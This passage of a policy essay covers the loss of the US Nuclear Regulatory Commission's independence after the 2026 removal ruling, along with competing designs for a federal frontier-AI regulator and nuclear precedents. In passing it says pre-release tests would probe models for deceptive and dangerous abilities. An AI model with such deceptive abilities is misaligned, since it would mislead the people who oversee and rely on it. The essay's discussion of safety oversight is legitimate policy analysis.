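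Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that an agency is not independent if the White House or other agencies are "telling the NRC how to do its business", and she believes that this affects public safety. She and Nieh partly differ over what independence means. Nieh means that the commissioners still decide each case themselves, and nobody has publicly identified a licence that the White House dictated. Macfarlane thinks the agency should also be free to set its own standards and methods. In her sense, the NRC has lost much of its independence, because the president has told it how long its reviews may take, which radiation standards to reconsider and how to organise its staff, and because his office must approve its significant rules.

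## Can Congress still protect a regulator from the president?

When the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC in June 2025, the law protected commissioners from removal without cause. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, protected its commissioners in the same words. A year later the Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC's commissioners. The justices did not rule on the NRC, but their reasoning gives little basis for treating it differently.

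### Humphrey's Executor

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a Federal Trade Commission that would support his New Deal, so he asked William Humphrey, a conservative Republican commissioner, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the lost salary.

Roosevelt had reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had upheld a president's dismissal of a postmaster and described a broad power to remove officials who carry out the law. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of a general law, and partly like a court, by judging whether companies had broken it. Because it exercised "no part of the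 executive power", they concluded, Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members.

That description was doubtful from the start, because the FTC also investigated companies and brought cases against them. The Court admitted in 1988 that these powers were at least partly executive, but it left the 1935 decision in place. By then Congress had relied on the decision to create dozens of agencies, including the AEC and the NRC.

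### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, and Roberts argued that a president can answer for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments on the understanding that the president could remove their heads. The dissenters replied that Congress had debated whether the president had this power at all, and had not considered whether a law could limit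 it.

Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them within the agency, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. More generally, he wrote, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An agency's expertise does not affect this test.

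Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it designed these agencies. Roberts answered that an agency insulated from the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress. The AEC's history partly supports him, since its commissioners were safe from dismissal but the Joint Committee pressed them hard over the hydrogen bomb. Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and the Kemeny Commission had reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island.

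Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, accepted that accountability matters but thought continuity and impartiality matter too, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance the three. The two branches had been creating such agencies since 1887. She put nuclear energy first among the subjects they had kept at a distance from party politics, and named the NRC among the agencies the ruling would probably change.

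She argued that the other protections weaken once the president can dismiss commissioners freely. For example, he can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about what would follow. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed that the president could not control them. The president can now control those agencies and veto any bill to take their powers back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect" and wanted the courts to limit how much lawmaking Congress may hand over. That remedy could also hurt a safety regulator, because the NRC's main standard, adequate protection, leaves nearly all the detail to the agency.

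On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that they did so because they saw the central bank as following the first national banks, which the founders had kept free of political interference.

### Does the ruling reach the NRC?

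The NRC issues binding rules, grants and refuses licences, decides disputes about them and fines companies. Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at Bracewell (2026), said these are the kinds of functions the majority assigned to the president. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats NRC commissioners as already removable by the president at will. A law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), makes the narrower claim that their protection from removal is vulnerable to challenge.

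The careful wording is correct because the Court ruled only on the FTC, but the NRC's clause seems unlikely to survive. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) rejects two possible defences. The NRC cannot claim the Federal Reserve's exception because it has no predecessor from the founding era. It also cannot rely on its work being dangerous and technical, because the majority made no exception for such work.

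Roberts reserved judgement on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, so Congress might try to move disputed reactor licences to a separate tribunal with judges whom the president could not remove at will. That would be risky, because the majority treated the FTC's judging of cases as an executive function. The day after the ruling, the Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly judges disputes over federal jobs. The Court's refusal set no precedent, but it left a lower court's decision against her in place.

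The majority suggested that a body which only investigates and informs Congress may have no executive power. If so, Congress could still protect an inspectorate that publishes what it finds but cannot give orders. This is uncertain, though, because Sotomayor thought the ruling might reach the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

The Court also did not decide whether a president may dictate the outcome of a particular licence application. The law gives that decision to the commissioners, so a president who wants a different outcome must persuade or replace them. The threat of removal may be enough to persuade commissioners who want to keep their jobs.

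The Regulatory Review argues that the ruling has made a nuclear accident more likely unless companies, insurers, Congress and the NRC make up for the lost independence. It gives a plausible account of how this could happen: a president who wants reactors quickly presses an overworked agency, and companies have grown used to letting the regulator judge what is safe. It does not estimate how much the risk has grown, and nobody has the data to do so.

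### What Congress can still do

*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, lists the mechanisms that the ruling left in place.

Senate consent has the firmest legal basis, because the Constitution requires it for senior officials. Senators can refuse a nominee whose only qualification is loyalty, and Congress could require Senate approval for some lower posts. But the Senate controls only who joins an agency. The president can still dismiss the agency's members and leave their seats empty. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, points out in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter* that the check is also weak when the president's party controls the Senate. When the other party controls the Senate, it can refuse to confirm the president's nominees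 unless he also nominates people it favours.

Congress can also impose procedural duties, such as publishing a draft rule, answering comments or holding a hearing. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general requirements. They produce a written record that a court can use to overturn a badly reasoned decision, and they slow down a president who wants to change policy. But they delay sensible changes just as much, which the NRC's critics already complain about.

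More drastically, Congress could take powers back by abolishing an agency, dividing it or writing the detailed standards itself, which would leave the president with less to control. But Congress cannot review reactor designs, and the ratchet Gorsuch described makes any such law hard to pass.

The remaining options are quorum rules, which set how many members must be present, and supermajority rules, which set how many must agree. The table assumes that the president's party holds three of a commission's five seats, as it did at the NRC in January 2026. It compares the NRC's rule, under which three members must be present and a majority of those present decides, with a rule that would require four votes in favour.

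| What the president does | Three present, majority decides | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses nobody | His party's three members can act alone | At least one minority member must agree |
| Dismisses one minority member | His party's three members can act alone | The other minority member must agree |
| Dismisses both minority members | The commission still works, and two votes are enough | The commission cannot act |

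Under the present rule, the president can remove every commissioner who opposes him and still have a working agency. If the commission needed four votes to act, dismissing one opponent would not help him, and dismissing both would halt the agency until the Senate confirmed someone new.

A halted NRC could not license a new reactor, adopt a stricter safety rule, or do anything else that needed a vote. Its staff might continue work that the commissioners had already delegated, and its chairman has separate emergency powers.

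Whether the threat of a halt restrains a president depends on what he wants. No one may build a commercial reactor without a licence, so a president who wants more reactors has good reason to keep a minority commissioner in office. A president who wanted only less regulation of existing plants might welcome the halt, because those plants already have licences and could keep running. The four-vote rule would be weaker still in an industry where companies may act without permission until a regulator stops them.

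The NRC nearly lost its ability to act in 2025. Hanson's dismissal left two Republicans and two Democrats on the commission, according to Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025). Martucci (2025) reported in *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* that both supporters and critics of nuclear power feared the vacancy would delay the NRC's reforms. Annie Caputo resigned in August, leaving only David Wright and the two Democrats until Ho Nieh joined on 4 December. If the president had dismissed either Democrat in those four months, the commission could not have acted, but he kept both.

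He may have had other reasons, but Kelliher would expect this of a president who needs an agency to function. Kelliher adds that opponents who keep their seats for this reason may become accommodating, because they know they can be removed next. A quorum rule can therefore keep commissioners in office while leaving their judgement open to pressure from the president.

Presidents can also get around these rules. A party-balance rule does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other main party, so he could nominate an independent, even one who had left the president's party just before the nomination. Some commissions have no fixed quorum, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress designed for five members, has operated with one member for more than a year.

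Kelliher expects presidents to challenge fixed quorums and party-balance rules in court, arguing that these too interfere with the president's powers. A four-vote rule would be especially vulnerable to such a challenge if Congress openly adopted it to discourage dismissals.

### Statute and custom

Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. We can't tell from that record alone whether the statute or custom kept earlier presidents from firing commissioners.

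Agencies without a removal clause are better evidence that custom protected regulators. Congress never wrote one for the Securities and Exchange Commission, yet Gorsuch notes that this had generally not prevented the commission from being independent. Kelliher lists six more such agencies, including the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. He thinks presidents could always have dismissed these agencies' members at will. Custom probably doesn't fully explain the Securities and Exchange Commission's independence, because some judges had assumed its members had the usual protection from removal even though no statute gave it to them.

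Hanson's case shows how little a statute may protect a commissioner once a president stops observing the custom. When he was dismissed, the removal clause was still law and *Humphrey's Executor* was still a precedent. But a dismissed commissioner has to sue to enforce the clause, and Hanson did not. In May 2025 the Supreme Court had already let the president keep a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her case continued.

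Much of the NRC's other independence never had a statute behind it:

| Feature | What it rested on | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from White House review of rules | Executive orders | A new executive order ended it |
| Expert committee's review of licence renewals | The NRC's own rules | The NRC issued a rule to end it |
| Most licensing procedures | The NRC's own rules | The NRC proposed to rewrite them on the president's orders |
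| Hearing before a construction permit | Statute | The hearing remains, with fewer required findings |
| Adequate protection of the public | Statute | Unchanged |

None of these changes needed a new law, but Congress is also considering changes to the statutes. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously approved six nuclear bills, including measures on mandatory hearings and independent technical review. Finan (2026) writes in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that how long they last will depend partly on whether they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. Bills need support from both parties to pass unanimously, which gives the next administration less reason to undo them.

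Gorsuch writes that in 2026 the government also moved tens of thousands of posts, some of them at independent agencies, into a category with much less protection from dismissal, and needed no new law to do so. If these include NRC management posts, the president could put pressure on staff well below the commissioners.

If Selin's findings still hold, losing removal protection may matter less from day to day than losing the exemption from White House review. But the executives in that survey answered when presidents rarely fired commissioners, so we cannot infer from their answers how commissioners behave after seeing a colleague dismissed.

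### Binding later governments

Congress used to be able to make a policy last by assigning it to officials whom the next president could not easily remove. Staggered terms also made change gradual. Kelliher observes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a single head, has repeatedly reversed its climate policy when the presidency changed parties. If each new president now removes the other party's commissioners, regulatory commissions will behave more like the EPA. A president could revive the custom of keeping those commissioners, but could not commit a successor to do the same.

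A statute that courts will enforce can still bind a president. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. According to The Regulatory Review, this protects the NRC, since the president cannot simply order it to adopt a convenient reading of "adequate protection". The protection is limited because somebody has to sue, usually after the NRC has issued the licence, and judges without technical training are poorly placed to review calculations of how reactor fuel will behave.

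Courts can enforce a precise law more easily than a vague one. The NRC's rules limit the public's radiation dose to 100 millirem a year, but a later commission can change that number. If Congress put it in a statute, no president could relax it without new legislation. However, the NRC could not tighten it by rule unless the statute allowed stricter limits, and Congress might take years to respond to new evidence.

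The president's veto makes it hard for Congress to take back a power it has granted. The veto also protects limits already in the law, because repealing them takes an act of Congress too. A government that wants to bind its successors therefore does best to write the limits into the law that grants the power. Congress wrote few such limits for nuclear safety. It let commissioners whom it believed the president could not dismiss decide most of what "adequate protection" meant.

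## Who wants an AI regulator like the NRC, and who objects?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that would require companies to register advanced models with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to protect it from industry pressure, whereas most of the protections Congress gave the NRC were against the president.

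Congress did not turn the framework into law. Leading AI companies had already made voluntary promises to President Biden in July 2023, including one to have insiders and outsiders test new models for dangerous behaviour. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. Three years later, no such federal regulations had taken effect.

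By then the government was already restricting AI models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that export controls in June led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and AI executives complained that it was improvising.

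In September several of those executives asked for rules, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to write them. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

### A commission like the NRC

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, invoked the NRC in June 2026 when he proposed a federal AI regulator. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House review of agency rules under President Obama, set out a fuller design that September in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). He compares the NRC, which has several members, with the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head, as models for the regulator. He prefers five members and a chair, because a group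 deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top of the agency.

He also sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure on it. But after the Supreme Court's ruling on removals, he thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the power to do so. He suggests that the president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

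The NRC's history gives little reason to rely on a president's public promise, though breaking one would at least be embarrassing. A statute protected Christopher Hanson from removal without cause, and he lost his seat anyway. A promise also wouldn't bind the next president, which would matter most to a company planning several years ahead.

Sunstein would let the commission write rules, investigate companies, demand reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is undecided about whether it should license models and whether the industry should fund it. Licensing matters a great deal because, without it, a president who wanted less regulation could leave the commission's seats empty and AI companies could still release models. A president who wants reactors, by contrast, needs a working NRC to license them.

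### Rival designs

Most of the other proposals would use an existing department or a private body. The Treasury's plan, which Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop, copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that the brokerage industry pays for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives FINRA its authority and leaves it much of the oversight of brokers. According to Claims Journal, the AI body would also report to the SEC, but according to a later account it would report to a Treasury official.

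Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan a few days before the Treasury's became known. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had been shown to work, companies would have to go through them to release a model in the United States.

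Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and see new models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have 30 days to report a safety incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

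John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require companies to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

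Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to set the standards. Government and outside experts would then test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest and wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place.

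The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. This official would write rules, receive incident reports and license private inspectors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. An organisation that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

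The table compares who would run each body and what it could stop. The third column assumes that courts apply the 2026 removal ruling to all of these bodies.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Who could dismiss the leader | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, including a chair | Probably the president | Emergency orders, with licensing undecided |
| Treasury's FINRA-like body | Undecided | Undecided, but its federal supervisor would answer to the president | Undecided |
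| Warner's AI Safety Board | A board in the Commerce Department | Probably the president or the commerce secretary | Enforceable standards and early access to models |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Undecided | Probably the president | Yes, but the company could go to court |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, for the standards | The president | Enforcement undecided |
| Sanders's agency | A cabinet secretary | The president | A pause until the agency exists |
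| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary | The commerce secretary, who answers to the president | Yes, by the secretary, for up to 90 days before renewal |

The FRONTIER Act gives up a protection that the Supreme Court left available, which is Senate consent to the person a president puts in charge. The under secretary would need only the commerce secretary's approval. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for specifying too little about the office that has to carry it out.

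Three of these plans also rely on the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's, since the department does not build AI models or pay companies to build them. But a commerce secretary who wants American companies to sell more AI abroad may find it hard to suspend their best product. These bills would make one secretary responsible for both promotion and regulation, which Congress separated for nuclear power in 1974.

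The department's existing group of AI testers shows how exposed such an office can be to political change. The government has renamed it twice since it began as the US AI Safety Institute. The law firm WilmerHale, advising companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask whether changes of leadership and staff have reduced the group's capacity and independence.

The FRONTIER Act would limit how the commerce secretary may use the power to stop a model. The secretary could suspend a model provisionally for 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent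 catastrophic risk. A president could still replace the secretary, but would find it harder to improvise restrictions like those of June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act's proposed safety standard is less demanding than the NRC's in one respect. Inspectors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so they could accept a larger risk from a more useful model. The NRC must find that a reactor adequately protects the public, however useful its electricity would be.

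### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after lunch at the White House, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies joined the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, but says it may later "make sense to codify these steps" in law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

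A reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he answered, according to Roll Call. On the Senate floor that day, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, gave the opposing view. He said the question was whether companies preparing for some of the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of shareholder value, and was not about any particular chief executive.

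The nuclear industry's experience partly supports each of them. Utilities policed one another after Three Mile Island, but they knew that the NRC could shut down a plant that ignored its peers. The accord does not put AI companies under a regulator with that kind of power.

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill the same day without a vote, which any senator can prevent. Cruz objected that it would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. If Cruz meant ordinary federal judges, they would be well protected, since they serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them. But judges can only review evidence that others have gathered, so his idea would still need an agency or auditor to test the models.

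### Would an NRC for AI stop progress?

Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objects that an NRC for AI would stop progress. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises Trump, made a related complaint in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. He said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal.

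Utilities stopped ordering reactors more because of weak demand than because of slow reviews. This only partly answers Scholl, because AI companies have customers and want to release new models as soon as they can, so a slow regulator would delay their products. Even a two-year review, which was quick for the NRC, would leave a model out of date before its release.

Supporters of a regulator can answer that nobody in Congress has proposed reviews of that length. Warner's board would have 45 days and Hassabis's body up to 30. Warner's bill would also require companies to give the board access to a model, which is a much lighter demand than getting the board's permission.

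Short reviews can become long ones, as the AEC's did in the late 1960s. The outcome for AI would depend on what the law allows when a review passes its deadline. If the company may then release its model, the regulator has to rush the review or abandon it. If the company must wait for approval, an understaffed regulator could hold up the whole industry without finding anything wrong.

### Can a regulator answer to the president and still be useful?

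On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats the post as a warning in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that since the Supreme Court's ruling, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, so each of the leading proposals ultimately relies on an official whom the president can fire at will. He thinks this is why the heads of AI companies say they want rules but fear the regulator.

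Gadinis points out that companies already have many of the necessary procedures. The major laboratories publish which capabilities would make them stop a release, and outside groups test some models beforehand. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. An internal office at Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. But he thinks companies can't themselves supply an outsider who checks that they followed their own procedures.

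He proposes a written standard and a body of auditors, as in accounting. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee that the profession set up. In 2001 the standard-setters separated from the industry that funded them, gave up their positions at firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the standard-setting board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. A president cannot change these standards by firing an official.

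This is an attractive design, but its history also weakens the case against government agencies. By Gadinis's own account, the accountants reformed their club after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and the SEC is among the regulators that can veto the new body's members. AI standards would likewise need a government to require them. In the United States that government would include the president, who could decline to enforce a standard even though he could not rewrite it.

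An agency under the president's control can still do useful work. The Environmental Protection Agency has never had a removal clause, and it has enforced pollution laws under presidents of both parties, though its policy has often changed with them. The president already has other means of holding back a model, as Anthropic learned in June. A statute that requires written reasons and lets a company go to court would restrain him more than the present arrangement does, but it would do less to make him act against a dangerous model he wanted released. Independent auditors who published their findings would help with that, so Gadinis's proposal would work better alongside an agency than in place of one.

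### Would the largest AI companies gain?

Some critics think a regulator would mainly help the companies that are already ahead. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Meta, which gave its models away, had its own reasons to oppose licences. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI spend their investors' money. They also ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws.

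The Treasury's plan is the most open to this objection because it would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting the safety standards. Hassabis wants the industry to fund the body he proposes, and his plan won praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who are usually rivals. They may simply want one predictable process, rather than an advantage over smaller companies. But a company that helps write a safety test can write one that its own models will pass.

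The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded tester with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more seats than the industry. The article warns that these representatives can still drift from the public's priorities as their own interests change. It proposes that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means.

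This arrangement would be stricter than the NRC's, but reactor owners cannot take their fees to another regulator. AI companies might be able to switch if they could pick their own private tester. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers hire their own inspectors, who would want to keep the contract. Because of this conflict of interest, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on the inspectors' independence.

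The FRONTIER Act answers the worry about smaller companies more directly, by placing the heaviest duties on the largest ones:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on its risks and disclose critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
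- A company with revenue above $5 billion that has also spent at least $10 billion must hire a licensed inspector as well.

A small company that adapts an existing model would usually fall below all of these thresholds. The rules could still favour incumbents if costs rose sharply just as a challenger grew large enough to compete, but a company that spends $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. Opposition from within the industry also counts against the idea that incumbents designed the rules for themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill.

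### Congress after the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Cantwell may now return to lead the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a better chance than it had in October. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

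A Senate majority will not be enough to create a regulator that the president opposes. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says the Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some wanted to compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping rules.

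Lawmakers have more freedom to change how Congress itself handles AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants the Senate to consider a select committee with enough resources to keep up with the technology. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership in the Senate, promised a joint committee of both houses and mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. Giella (2026) describes his plan in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*.

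Congress tried something similar with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which few other legislators knew enough to contradict. Van Hollen would keep the existing committees and give them a larger part in overseeing AI, so his joint committee would have more competition than that one did. Hickok and Rotenberg, who are also concerned about secrecy, fault Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023 and want the next leader to conduct it in public.

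## Where does the comparison between reactors and frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

Supporters of an AI regulator cite different nuclear precedents. Ro Khanna invoked the NRC, a separate safety regulator. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had the AEC both promote and regulate reactors. In it, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that a country facing a rival power and a disruptive technology needs a single, clear set of federal rules that encourages commercial development.

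How well the comparison works depends on the feature and the period:

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with a rival | Soviet Union and Britain | China | AEC, 1950s |
| Military and civilian uses | Shared science, mostly separate plants | Often the same model | AEC, 1947–1974 |
| Builders | A few manufacturers, dozens of utilities | About six leading US companies | AEC, 1950s |
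| Secrecy | State secrets | Mostly trade secrets | AEC, in its effects |
| Expertise | Government laboratories first, companies later | Mostly companies | NRC, but more extreme |
| Severe accidents | Rare, with physical causes that engineers can trace | No agreed estimate of the risk | AEC, before 1975 |
| Origin | Government monopoly | Private companies | None |
| Main ingredient | Scarce material | Weights that anyone can copy | None |
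| Life of the product | Decades | Often months | None |

### Where the likeness is close

Nuclear power and frontier AI are closely alike in that each involves a race with a rival, but this supports de La Bruyère and Picarsic less than they suggest. They credit the 1954 framework with helping America to lead in nuclear technology "safely and securely". The AEC did help to create a large industry, but it also permitted the Fermi reactor before its advisers had the safety evidence they wanted, because waiting might have delayed an important programme. An AI regulator with orders to help beat China would be similarly tempted to approve a promising model that did badly in a safety test.

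Military and civilian uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little fissile uranium to explode like a bomb, so after 1974 the NRC could regulate power plants while another agency made weapons. An AI model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in an enemy's. A civilian AI regulator would often make decisions about models the military wanted to use. Congress would need to specify who has the final say when the two disagree, as it did in 1946 by letting the armed services appeal the AEC's decisions to the president.

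Because so few companies build frontier models, a regulator could watch each one closely. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. Finding staff who understand the technology would be harder. The AEC had built reactors in its own laboratories before it licensed anyone else's, and the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. The government has not built frontier models, so an AI regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated, and might later lose them back to those companies.

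### Copies and speed

The AEC's original monopoly was possible because fissile material is scarce and physical, so the government could own all of it, count it and take it back. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a computer file. Once a company publishes them or a thief copies them, revoking the company's licence does not bring them back. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, adds that nuclear plants are massive constructions, whereas criminals could use AI from any ordinary-looking office.

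Training a frontier model still takes many advanced chips, AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. A regulator therefore has the most control before and during training, and for as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. If customers can use a model only through the company's computers, the company can still switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. A plant operates for decades, so a review of several years is short by comparison. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, it would release about 45 in the 18 months that President Trump's order gives the NRC to review one reactor. Many would be small improvements, but a regulator would have to examine the models to know which ones.

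Progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. At that rate, the models would improve as much during an 18-month review as they once did in three years.

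An AI regulator could use AI to speed up its own work. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the NRC already does. Guerra and Khlaaf object to using language models to write licensing documents, because licensing is supposed to make people reason about why a plant is safe. Even if they are wrong, a review cut from 18 months to six would still be too slow if every model needed separate approval.

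### How safe is safe enough?

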